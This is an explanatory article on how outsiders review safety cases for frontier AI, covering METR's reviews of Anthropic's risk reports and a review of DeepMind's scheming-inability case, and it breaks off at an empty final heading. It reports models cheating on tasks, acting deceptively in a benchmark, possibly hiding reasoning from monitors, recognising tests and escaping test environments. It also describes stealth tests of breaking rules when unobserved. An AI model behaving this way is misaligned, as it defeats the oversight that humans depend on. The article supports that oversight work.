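# How outside experts and the public review safety cases for frontier AI systems

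## What a safety case is and what outsiders need to judge one

A safety case is an organised argument, based on evidence, that people can safely use a system for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and regulators in those industries often have to approve them before granting a licence. In recent years, researchers, governments and companies have begun to adapt the practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

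Industrial safety used to rely on setting design rules and checking that companies followed them. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that rules gave a company little reason to work out whether its plant as a whole was safe. Safety cases were introduced as the alternative. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that they start from the assumption that the system is unsafe and leave it to the developer to argue otherwise. The developer has to explain why its test results add up to safety; the results alone are not enough, nor is a list of good practices it followed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls these arguments "defensible", which suggests that someone should be able to challenge them. Finding someone to do this is hard for frontier AI, because the developers employ most of the experts,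 hold most of the information and usually decide who gets to see it.

### A small invented example

Suppose a company called Larch wants to offer a chat assistant, Fern, to any adult who opens an account. Larch's staff worry that Fern could help someone make a poison gas. Their safety case might look like this.

| Part | What Larch writes |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim (the conclusion of the whole case) | For the next twelve months Fern, as a chat window with a filter on dangerous requests, is safe enough with respect to poison gas. |
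| Acceptability criterion (the level of risk below which Fern counts as safe enough) | Fern raises a person's chance of making the gas by no more than 5 percentage points over a search engine. |
| Sub-claim A | People without training in chemistry stay within that limit. |
| Evidence for A | In a trial with a harmless stand-in recipe, 3 of 20 volunteers succeeded with Fern and 2 of 20 with a search engine. |
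| Sub-claim B | Trained chemists, who could get more out of Fern, cannot get past the filter. |
| Evidence for B | Ten chemists tried for two weeks and failed. |
| Assumptions | The volunteers and chemists resemble real attackers. Fern performed as well in the trial as it can. Nobody steals the model and removes the filter. |

The trial is too small to show that the risk is within the limit Larch set itself. The measured difference, 15% minus 10%, is 5 percentage points, which is just inside the limit. But each group had only 20 people, so chance could have changed the figures a great deal. The 95% confidence interval for the difference (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from about 15 points in Fern's favour to about 25 points against it, so the results are compatible with a risk five times the limit.

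A specific reason for doubt like this one is called a defeater. Larch's case has others. Real attackers might keep trying for longer than two weeks. Fern might be able to tell a trial from ordinary use and behave differently in it, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. If Larch lets Fern order supplies from a laboratory catalogue in month five, the stated setting no longer exists and Larch needs a new case. Finally, someone at Larch chose the figure of 5, which can't be derived from chemistry or statistics.

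Real criteria can be much harder to check. In a sketch of a safety case for a current AI system, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Nobody can confirm that a system's risk is below this threshold just by watching it operate. If n years pass without an event, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/n, so lowering the bound to 10⁻⁷ would take about 30 million years without an event. The case has to rely on reasoning instead, and the sketch uses an "inability argument" that the system lacks certain dangerous capabilities and so could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that a case like it would be sound.

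In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say that full and correct safety cases for frontier AI are not yet possible. The open problems they list include how to word the top-level claim and how to quantify confidence in an argument.

### Who writes them now, and for which decisions

AI companies' work on safety cases grew out of their safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies on which dangerous abilities to look for in new models and what to do on finding them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve of them. A safety case covers a single system. It has to show that the company kept to its framework and also justify the framework itself, for instance by explaining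 why a model just below a danger threshold is safe enough to release.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ties its safety cases to "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm such as a chemical attack. Under the process that Google DeepMind (2025) set out in February, staff develop safeguards, write a safety case arguing that these have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and submit it to a corporate governance body, which must approve it before general release. In September the company extended these reviews to large internal rollouts, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Under Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company judges whether its safeguards are sufficient before external release and, where the concern is a model's ability to do AI research, before high-risk internal use. It can continue developing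 a model without making that judgement.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, periodically publishes risk reports in which it argues how large the risks from its models are. These reports serve the same purpose as a safety case.

OpenAI has moved safety cases to an earlier stage, training. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company now prepares explicit safety cases before certain reinforcement learning runs, according to BusinessToday's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts.) OpenAI was more guarded in its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* of 28 September, which said that "structured safety documentation" should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount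 to a safety case, but the company called that standard an "aspirational north star". By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

Each of these companies both writes the case and makes the decision. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues put a red team between these two steps to attack the argument and, if necessary, send it back to its writer. OpenAI's guidelines include a similar check. 卜淑情 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, that another member of the team looks for holes in the case and writes a dissent report, which the people running the training have to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each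 of whom can veto the run. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the vetoes but wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have them too, so that they would not be limited to one level of management.

### Why the author is a poor judge

People arguing that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and interpret doubtful results favorably. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, and honest people have it too. Larch's staff saw 3 successes against 2 and took this as proof that they had met their limit because they were looking for that proof. A dissent report should help, but its author is still a colleague who works to the same schedule and has probably absorbed many of the same assumptions. Independent reviewers can also fail, as when the one who examined the safety case for Britain's Nimrod military aircraft missed a fatal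 fault.

The other problem is commercial pressure. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two employees had e-mailed executives to warn about poor monitoring of new models during testing, and that release deadlines took priority. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked other organisations. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, resigned and wrote that a company sprinting "from one launch to the next" was not taking the care he thought necessary. According to *Time for trial and error is over* in The Business Times, OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

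That reply is partly right, because a developer can reach an unwelcome conclusion about its own product. OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers found higher levels of deception than in the model's predecessor. But when a release goes ahead, outsiders can't tell whether the model passed because it was safe or because its release was due.

### Four jobs under one name

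"External review" can mean at least four different tasks, and a company that commissions one does not automatically get the others.

An outsider can test the model, review the argument, or audit the company's practices. Testing Fern might mean repeating the trial with 400 volunteers. Reviewing the argument may involve no testing. The reviewer asks whether 40 volunteers can support sub-claim A, or whether novices and chemists together cover everyone Larch should worry about. An auditor would check whether the filter runs on every account, and whether Larch ran an earlier trial that went badly and left it out of the safety case.

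The remaining task is to decide whether the leftover risk is acceptable, and technical skill is not enough to settle that. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set this threshold itself and describes it as high. When Google weighs whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers what other companies' public models can already do. If a rival has released an equally capable model with few safeguards, Google may judge that its own release adds little risk. A reviewer could find every step of that reasoning valid and still think it a bad way to decide how much risk the public should accept.

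OpenAI itself has said that some of these decisions are not for companies to make. BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that whether to go ahead with AI that improves itself must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". In a later proposal, OpenAI wrote that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) noted that the proposal left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

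### What the developer has and the outsider lacks

The most familiar inequality between developers and outsiders is in expertise. For example, the same OpenAI proposal would measure AI progress partly by perplexity, an indicator of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. An outsider who did not know this could see a flat curve and conclude that the models had stopped improving.

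Buhl and colleagues treat the gap in expertise as a reason to use safety cases. They argue that developers know the most about their systems, so developers should work out what makes a system safe and bear the burden of showing it. But the same gap makes a safety case hard to check. Reviewing one takes a fresh judgement every time, whereas an inspector with a rulebook can usually see whether a company broke a rule. Buhl and colleagues concede that inadequate cases will sometimes pass. They also warn that regulators who no longer have to specify good practice may rely on the industry for knowledge and develop less of their own. They therefore want developers and regulators to build the capacity to review safety cases before anyone relies on them for big decisions. If a law made Larch write a safety case and nobody on hand could spot the hole in the trial, the document would create a false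 sense of security.

Outside experts also need access to information, and they may not get it even when they know exactly what to ask for. Much of what outsiders learn comes from a company's own researchers, and the company decides how freely they may talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One had co-led its safety case programme, and another had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify much narrower access for outside auditors. OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach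 of trust’*. The company also repeated its commitment to bring in outside assessors, and it signed agreements with four of them in November. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, OpenAI could decide how much access to give outsiders.

Standing is a recognised right to receive information, to be heard, to get an answer or to challenge a decision. A skilled reviewer with a complete set of documents may still have no standing, and the company can then release the model without addressing her comments. Google's framework provides for external parties "where required or appropriate", and where no law requires them, Google judges what is appropriate. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

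### Five questions to ask of any review

How far a particular review got past these inequalities depends on its terms, and five questions bring most of them out.

1. Who chose the reviewers, and who paid them?
2. What could they see? A public summary, the full case and the company's internal records support very different conclusions.
3. Who controlled publication? Apollo Research, one of the four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November, may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
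4. What did the review change, in the safety case or in the decision?
5. Who spoke for the affected public, the people who would bear the harm if the case were wrong? For Fern these include commuters in a station where someone releases the gas, most of whom have never opened an account with Larch.

A review works if it finds real flaws, if its findings change the case or the decision, and if people outside the company have good reason to believe it. A review can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Larch might hire a statistician in confidence, rerun the trial properly and fix the filter, but the public would have only Larch's word for it. Or Larch might let her publish everything, including the 25 points, and launch Fern on the planned date anyway.

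## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published three reviews of arguments that Anthropic had written about the safety of its own models. For each review, METR's staff read material that the public could not see, questioned Anthropic about it, and published grades for the main claims.

The earliest of METR's three reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, came out in October 2025 and covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* followed in March 2026 and covered a later model, Opus 4.6. Both concern sabotage, by which Anthropic means actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* came out in May and dealt with whether Opus 4.6 could take over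 the work of researchers. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion all three times, but it thought less of the argument each time.

### What Anthropic argued

Anthropic uses its models for AI safety research, and a misaligned model could sabotage that work by consistently doing it slightly badly, in ways that look like ordinary error. It could also leave a hidden flaw in code, slip bad examples into its successor's training data, or copy itself to computers outside the company. In 2025 Anthropic listed nine such pathways and argued that Opus 4 added little risk along any of them.

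Three general claims supported all nine arguments. The first was that Opus 4 makes too many mistakes on long tasks to carry out a complicated plan. The second was that it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or evidence of what it did on complex tasks, even when asked to. The third was that it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible.

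With the case laid out like this, a reviewer can see how an error in one claim would weaken others. If Opus 4 can hide its reasoning after all, people who monitor that reasoning will catch less, and the tests behind the claim about its goals will be weaker evidence. METR still complained that Anthropic had not said which evidence mattered most, so readers could not tell which test result, if wrong, would invalidate the conclusion.

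### How a review works

The 2025 review began on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small team at METR its full draft report and a copy without the passages it planned to withhold from the public. Anthropic also gave the team an internal group's critique of the draft, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence for its decision that Opus 4 fell below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR's staff could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel, and Anthropic let them ask Apollo Research what it had seen when testing an early version of Opus 4.

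METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of ten assumptions on which its assessment would depend. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. METR had used a similar list with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5. Several of the assumptions concern the model's history, for example that nobody had trained it in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and that it had never appeared to fail a test on purpose. Others concern METR's access, for example that METR could get roughly the same performance out of the model as Anthropic's own staff had. Another is a catch-all assumption that Anthropic was withholding nothing researchers would consider essential for estimating how capable the model might be of dangerous actions on its own.

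Outside reviewers can't ask about a training method they have never heard of, so the catch-all makes the company responsible for disclosing it. If the company stays silent, it has made a false statement in writing, which is more serious than leaving something out of a report. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR published its ten assumptions but was unable to release Anthropic's answers to the public.

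After reading the answers, METR asked for more detail on five subjects. It asked how Anthropic checked the accuracy of its monitors, what Anthropic knew about a "deceptive AI" persona that appeared in early versions of the model, and how much more computation went into Opus 4 than its predecessors. It also asked about training pressure on the model's written reasoning, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.

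As another check on the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could approach these people and others privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. One interview is weak support for ten assumptions, since an employee on one team may not know what another team did to the model.

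METR graded each major claim in three ways.

- **Adequacy of information:** did Anthropic explain its evidence clearly, without gaps that it could easily have filled?
- **Analytical rigour:** does the reasoning support the claim, and is Anthropic only as confident as the evidence allows?
- **Agreement:** does METR think that the claim is well supported, by the report or by evidence from elsewhere?

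METR also graded its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue is likely to affect the conclusion. Anthropic decided whether a risk that is very low but not negligible is low enough, which the grades do not cover, and nobody in the procedure represented the people who would bear the risk.

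Next, METR commented on the redactions, using four tests:

1. Scope: what kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much of it?
2. Justification: does the reviewer accept the reasons that Anthropic gave in public?
3. Balance: did Anthropic weigh its own legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency?
4. Materiality: does any of the hidden text bear on a point where the reviewer disagrees with the report?

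In 2025 Anthropic redacted small amounts of technical detail, such as how it filters training data. METR thought this reasonable but asked for a public summary of some redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. Anthropic then added some information about that evidence. The March 2026 report had five redactions, all of which METR accepted. METR noted, however, that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, and that another passage, labelled as intellectual property, was only commercially sensitive.

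These tests cover only text that Anthropic redacted from the report. In March the company also privately gave METR information that had never been in the report, and METR did not examine whether the report should have included it. The section that METR reviewed in May had no marked redactions, although it relied substantially on internal evidence that Anthropic had not published.

The last step was publication review. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic read each review before it came out.

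### What METR's questions changed in 2025

Anthropic revised its report several times in response to METR's comments. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so Anthropic and METR resolved more than 11 of the original 23.

The most valuable correction concerned the model's written reasoning. Models like Opus 4 write out a chain of thought before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of bad intent. This works only if the chain of thought reflects what the model is doing. If training penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it.

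On the checklist, Anthropic had answered that the amount of such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible. It rewrote parts of the report and later explained publicly, in the documentation for its model Haiku 4.5, how it had dealt with the problem in several models.

METR had caught an important error in the safety case, because Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning depended partly on this point. METR did this without inspecting any training code. It asked a specific question twice, which was enough to get Anthropic's staff to check what they had got wrong.

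METR's main remaining disagreement was about the same weakness. Opus 4 might have learned not to put misaligned aims into words, and could then pursue them without writing a plan that a monitor could find. METR called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. The model might also recognise tests just as automatically, and so behave well in Anthropic's alignment tests without leaving any sign that it knew it was being tested. METR thought all this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and people's experience with earlier models, and still agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low.

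### A harder case in 2026

METR had more trouble with the argument for Opus 4.6. The table counts the grades in the final version of each review. The claims differ between reviews, so the counts are only roughly comparable.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models |
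| Claims graded | 16 | 15 | 5 |
| Claims with which METR fully agreed | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Claims with significant flaws in the reasoning | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Start of review | 20 August | 11 February | 6 March |
| Date of review | 28 October | 12 March | 8 May |

In March, METR raised two major objections. One was that Anthropic's alignment tests might not be sensitive enough. Many of them used scenarios written by AI, including "honeypots", which test whether a model will misbehave when tempted. METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise that these scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how often this happened or how it affected the model's behaviour.

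Opus 4.6 also misbehaved outside these tests. While measuring how long a task it could complete, METR found 19 runs in which it cheated, against 5 for Opus 4.5, although METR had not checked the two models in quite the same way. In Vending-Bench, an external test, Opus 4.6 acted deceptively, sometimes while remarking that it seemed to be in a game. None of this amounted to a plan for sabotage, but Anthropic had missed some of it in its assessment, and METR suspected there was more to find. METR marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment.

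The other objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. The main source was a small survey of Anthropic's own employees.

METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and by 3 March Anthropic had revised its report. METR then removed two significant and six minor issues from its review. The first significant issue was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main way for a model to acquire dangerous goals, although a model might also acquire them earlier in training. In the second, METR asked Anthropic to state more clearly what abilities a saboteur would need, ideally in a testable form. METR published its reviews of both versions, so anyone can see which issues the revision resolved. Anthropic had not yet released the revised report, and METR (2026) expected the public version to have similar but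 not necessarily identical wording.

Anthropic wrote in its report that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model's scores were probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about the other experiments in the report.

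### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic relied on the employee survey because most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6 and no longer showed the model's limits. It asked 16 employees whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and reported that none believed it could.

Five of the 16 had originally answered otherwise. Three had said such a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may well be true, but a company that follows up only with the people who gave the worrying answer can only move the result in the reassuring direction. METR thought the five might have felt some pressure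 to change their minds. It had no reason to believe the pressure was strong, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

In March METR accepted that all five had changed their answers to no. For the May review Anthropic supplied the questionnaire and more details about the follow-up, and METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and reported the result as if the answer were no. The correct result was fifteen noes and one missing answer. METR treated the miscount as a significant issue but dropped it from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to fix the wording.

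Even a clean 0 of 16 would prove little. Suppose that Anthropic had drawn the 16 at random, and that a share *p* of all its staff believed the model could do the job. The chance that none of those believers would turn up in the sample is (1 − *p*)¹⁶. If a tenth of the staff believed it, the chance would be 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, so nearly one survey in five would miss them completely. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

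(1 − *p*)¹⁶ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

A result of 0 of 16 is compatible with up to about 17% of the staff thinking that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. Leaving out the missing answer raises this limit to 18%. If the original answers had stood, the result would have been 5 of 16, or 31%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 59%. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, Anthropic would have needed about 300 employees to all say no.

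METR considered the sample size a minor issue. It was more concerned about the form's answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at zero. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been 0 of 16, and asking 300 people would not have helped. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

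The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. They read at the start that the survey was one of Anthropic's main inputs on whether to rule out ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards. The crucial question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own productivity, based on its experience running randomised trials with programmers.

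### Why a bad argument can have a true conclusion

Anthropic used this survey to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, since the model could not do the job of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so it inferred that the model could not automate those either. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

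METR also saw gaps higher up in the argument. One was that research might speed up dangerously without full automation, if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction. METR also thought that AI research was probably a good early indicator for other fields, but it wanted an explicit argument for this, which Anthropic had not given.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this. It would probably have disagreed if it had been forced to rely on that evidence alone. These judgments are consistent because whether the risk is very low is a separate question from whether Anthropic's argument shows that it is. Suppose that a university repeated Larch's trial with 400 volunteers and found that Fern made no difference. Fern would be within Larch's limit, but Larch's own trial would still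 have been too small to show it.

METR based its conclusion partly on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and partly on months of public use, which had produced no credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shown METR evidence, including an analysis of how Anthropic's staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this useful but still needed the outside evidence before it would call the risk very low.

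The weak argument matters even though its conclusion held up. A company is supposed to have its argument ready before it decides whether to release a model, and in February Anthropic did not yet have the evidence from months of public use. That evidence also doesn't cover the next model, whereas Anthropic could repeat the survey for a much stronger one and might well get 0 of 16 again. In the sabotage report it published that month, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out this level of ability required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

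METR's severity scale doesn't clearly separate its verdict on a conclusion from its verdict on the argument for it. An issue counts as critical only if it is serious enough to make METR disagree with the key conclusion, so a very weak argument can avoid the label if METR has good reasons of its own to accept the conclusion. METR said that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and, if it didn't get a good answer, classed some issues as critical. A reader who looks only at the grades will see that METR agreed with four of the five claims and found no critical issues, and could easily miss that METR thought the case had failed.

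### What the design could not catch

Much of what METR knew came from Anthropic, and METR often had no way to check it. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computation had gone into its models. In March it learned that an automated scan for bad incentives in the model's training tasks had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic said staff had looked at these tasks and found nothing worse than in the rest. This reassured METR considerably, but METR was again relying on the company's description.

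The correction about written reasoning should be interpreted the same way. It shows that an honest company will find and admit mistakes if a reviewer asks good questions. A dishonest company could have repeated that the pressure was negligible, and a single staff interview would probably not have exposed it. METR's accounts of the two 2026 reviews mention neither an assurance checklist nor any staff interviews. In March, METR instead asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about particular passages. These probably suited the report better than a standard list, but a reviewer who asks only about what is in the report is less likely to learn what the company omitted.

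Anthropic could also have stopped METR from publishing. In 2025 the two had an informal understanding that Anthropic would read the review only to prevent leaks, and Anthropic changed nothing. In March 2026 Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, which METR disclosed and explained by saying that they were still piloting the process. METR reworded its description of one minor issue because it would have revealed too much about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor. Anthropic had the same veto in May, and that review was published without redactions.

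There is no sign that Anthropic used the veto or threatened to, but outsiders can't tell what a reviewer would have written without it. Three published reviews that agree with the company are less convincing if the company could have blocked one that disagreed. METR had some protection in 2026 because Anthropic let it say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if none appeared. METR said it wanted to limit future publication review to redactions, and publication rights came up again in later talks about assessors working inside the companies.

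Anthropic dates its release of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report to 10 February 2026, and METR began its official review a day later, when the model was already public. METR finished 29 days after it started, which is quick for work of this kind, but too late to influence the model's release. METR also used the delay as evidence, admitting that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use "for weeks" without major incidents.

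The May review took nine weeks and was out of date in another way, because it applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not to Claude Mythos Preview. In a reply that appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company first had models of that class in February. So while METR spent March and April examining whether Opus 4.6 could automate research, Anthropic already had a more capable model. The reviews led to a better report and some good recommendations, such as monitoring nearly all staff sessions with the coding tool Claude Code instead of about 10%. METR does not claim that the reviews changed a decision to release a model.

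METR reviewed only part of the February risk report, leaving out the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic revised its February verdict on this subject for the worse in August 2026. For 11 months, its filters against bioweapon requests had been off for contractors who were giving feedback on its models. METR might not have discovered this even if Anthropic had asked it to review those sections. But readers who saw in May that METR agreed about "the risk report" would have been wrong to take that as reassurance about biological weapons.

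### When Anthropic has to ask for a review

Anthropic's current rules would not have required any of the three reviews. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, requires the company to obtain an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted".

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is running, or is expected to run, at double its earlier rate, probably because AI is doing the research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, called this standard "a very high bar" when a version of the rule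 appeared in February. A report is significantly redacted if the public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer (who is in charge of the policy), its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that works alongside the board, can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

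This rule requires Anthropic to bring in an outsider once it decides that a model can automate AI research, but the May review was about how poor the company's evidence on that question had been. If a survey misses this ability, the requirement will not apply. An outsider's judgement would be most useful before the company decides that a model has crossed the threshold.

Since 29 April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a public or private external review of all or part of any risk report, whether or not the two conditions hold. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested a review by the time Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. Mowshowitz thought the Trust should at least request one next time. The August report did include a review by Claude of its chapter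 on misalignment. In that chapter, Anthropic listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed. METR had been telling Anthropic this since October.

Reviewers need significant experience in testing for dangerous abilities and should know how such tests can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, which rules out a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither may the people doing the review or anyone above them in the organisation. These people also may not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at the company.

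A full review under the policy would fix some of the problems with METR's reviews. Reviewers would have to keep confidential information secret but could otherwise publish what they liked, including complaints about how Anthropic had treated them. At least one reviewer would have to see every section, so the review could not leave out the section on biological weapons. The policy does less about timing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report before it goes to the board and the Trust. Reviewers get it within a week of that approval and have 30 days to comment, so their findings would normally arrive after management had approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to work towards having the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

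METR has continued to examine Anthropic, which was one of the four developers in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. By late October, METR had commented on Anthropic's risk reporting again. Mowshowitz headed his item on those comments "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", a description that also fits METR's May review.

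## A review of Google DeepMind's safety case from public documents

Anthropic let METR read private material and question its staff, but if a company publishes its safety case, outsiders can review it without the company's help. Google DeepMind published one in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues. They argued that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend.

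About a year later, a team of outside reviewers looked for flaws in the argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) praised DeepMind's clear reasoning and thoughtful tests, but concluded that the case had important gaps if DeepMind meant it to support a decision to use the model.

### Two abilities a schemer would need

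DeepMind's case is an inability argument, like the one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. The argument doesn't depend on whether Gemini's aims are good, which is an advantage because nobody knows how to prove that they are.

DeepMind considered the harm a model could do by sabotaging the company's code, research or decisions. It argued that, for any of these, the model would need both situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own setting, and stealth, the ability to get around human oversight. Basic situational awareness would be enough, but the model's stealth would have to match that of the most skilled humans.

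DeepMind set a high bar for stealth by comparing AI with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed.

The argument has a simple logical form:

1. Severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness.
2. Gemini lacks stealth, or it lacks situational awareness.
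3. Therefore Gemini cannot cause severe harm.

This argument is valid, and its conclusion holds even if DeepMind is wrong about one of the two abilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that DeepMind is 90% sure that Gemini lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks awareness, and that the two are independent. The chance that Gemini has both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so DeepMind can be 99% sure of its conclusion. If either ability were enough for severe harm, DeepMind would have to show that Gemini lacks both, and its confidence would fall to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. DeepMind's confidence therefore depends heavily on the claim in the first step that severe harm requires both abilities.

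For the second step, DeepMind used eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two of them. In "Max Tokens", the task calls for a longer answer than a setting in the model's own configuration lets it write at a time, so the model can succeed only if it detects the limit and changes the setting. In "Strategic Rule Breaking", the model works as a customer support agent and can close more tickets by ignoring the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To get the highest score, the model has to identify when it can break the rules without being penalised.

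### Six people, one day a week

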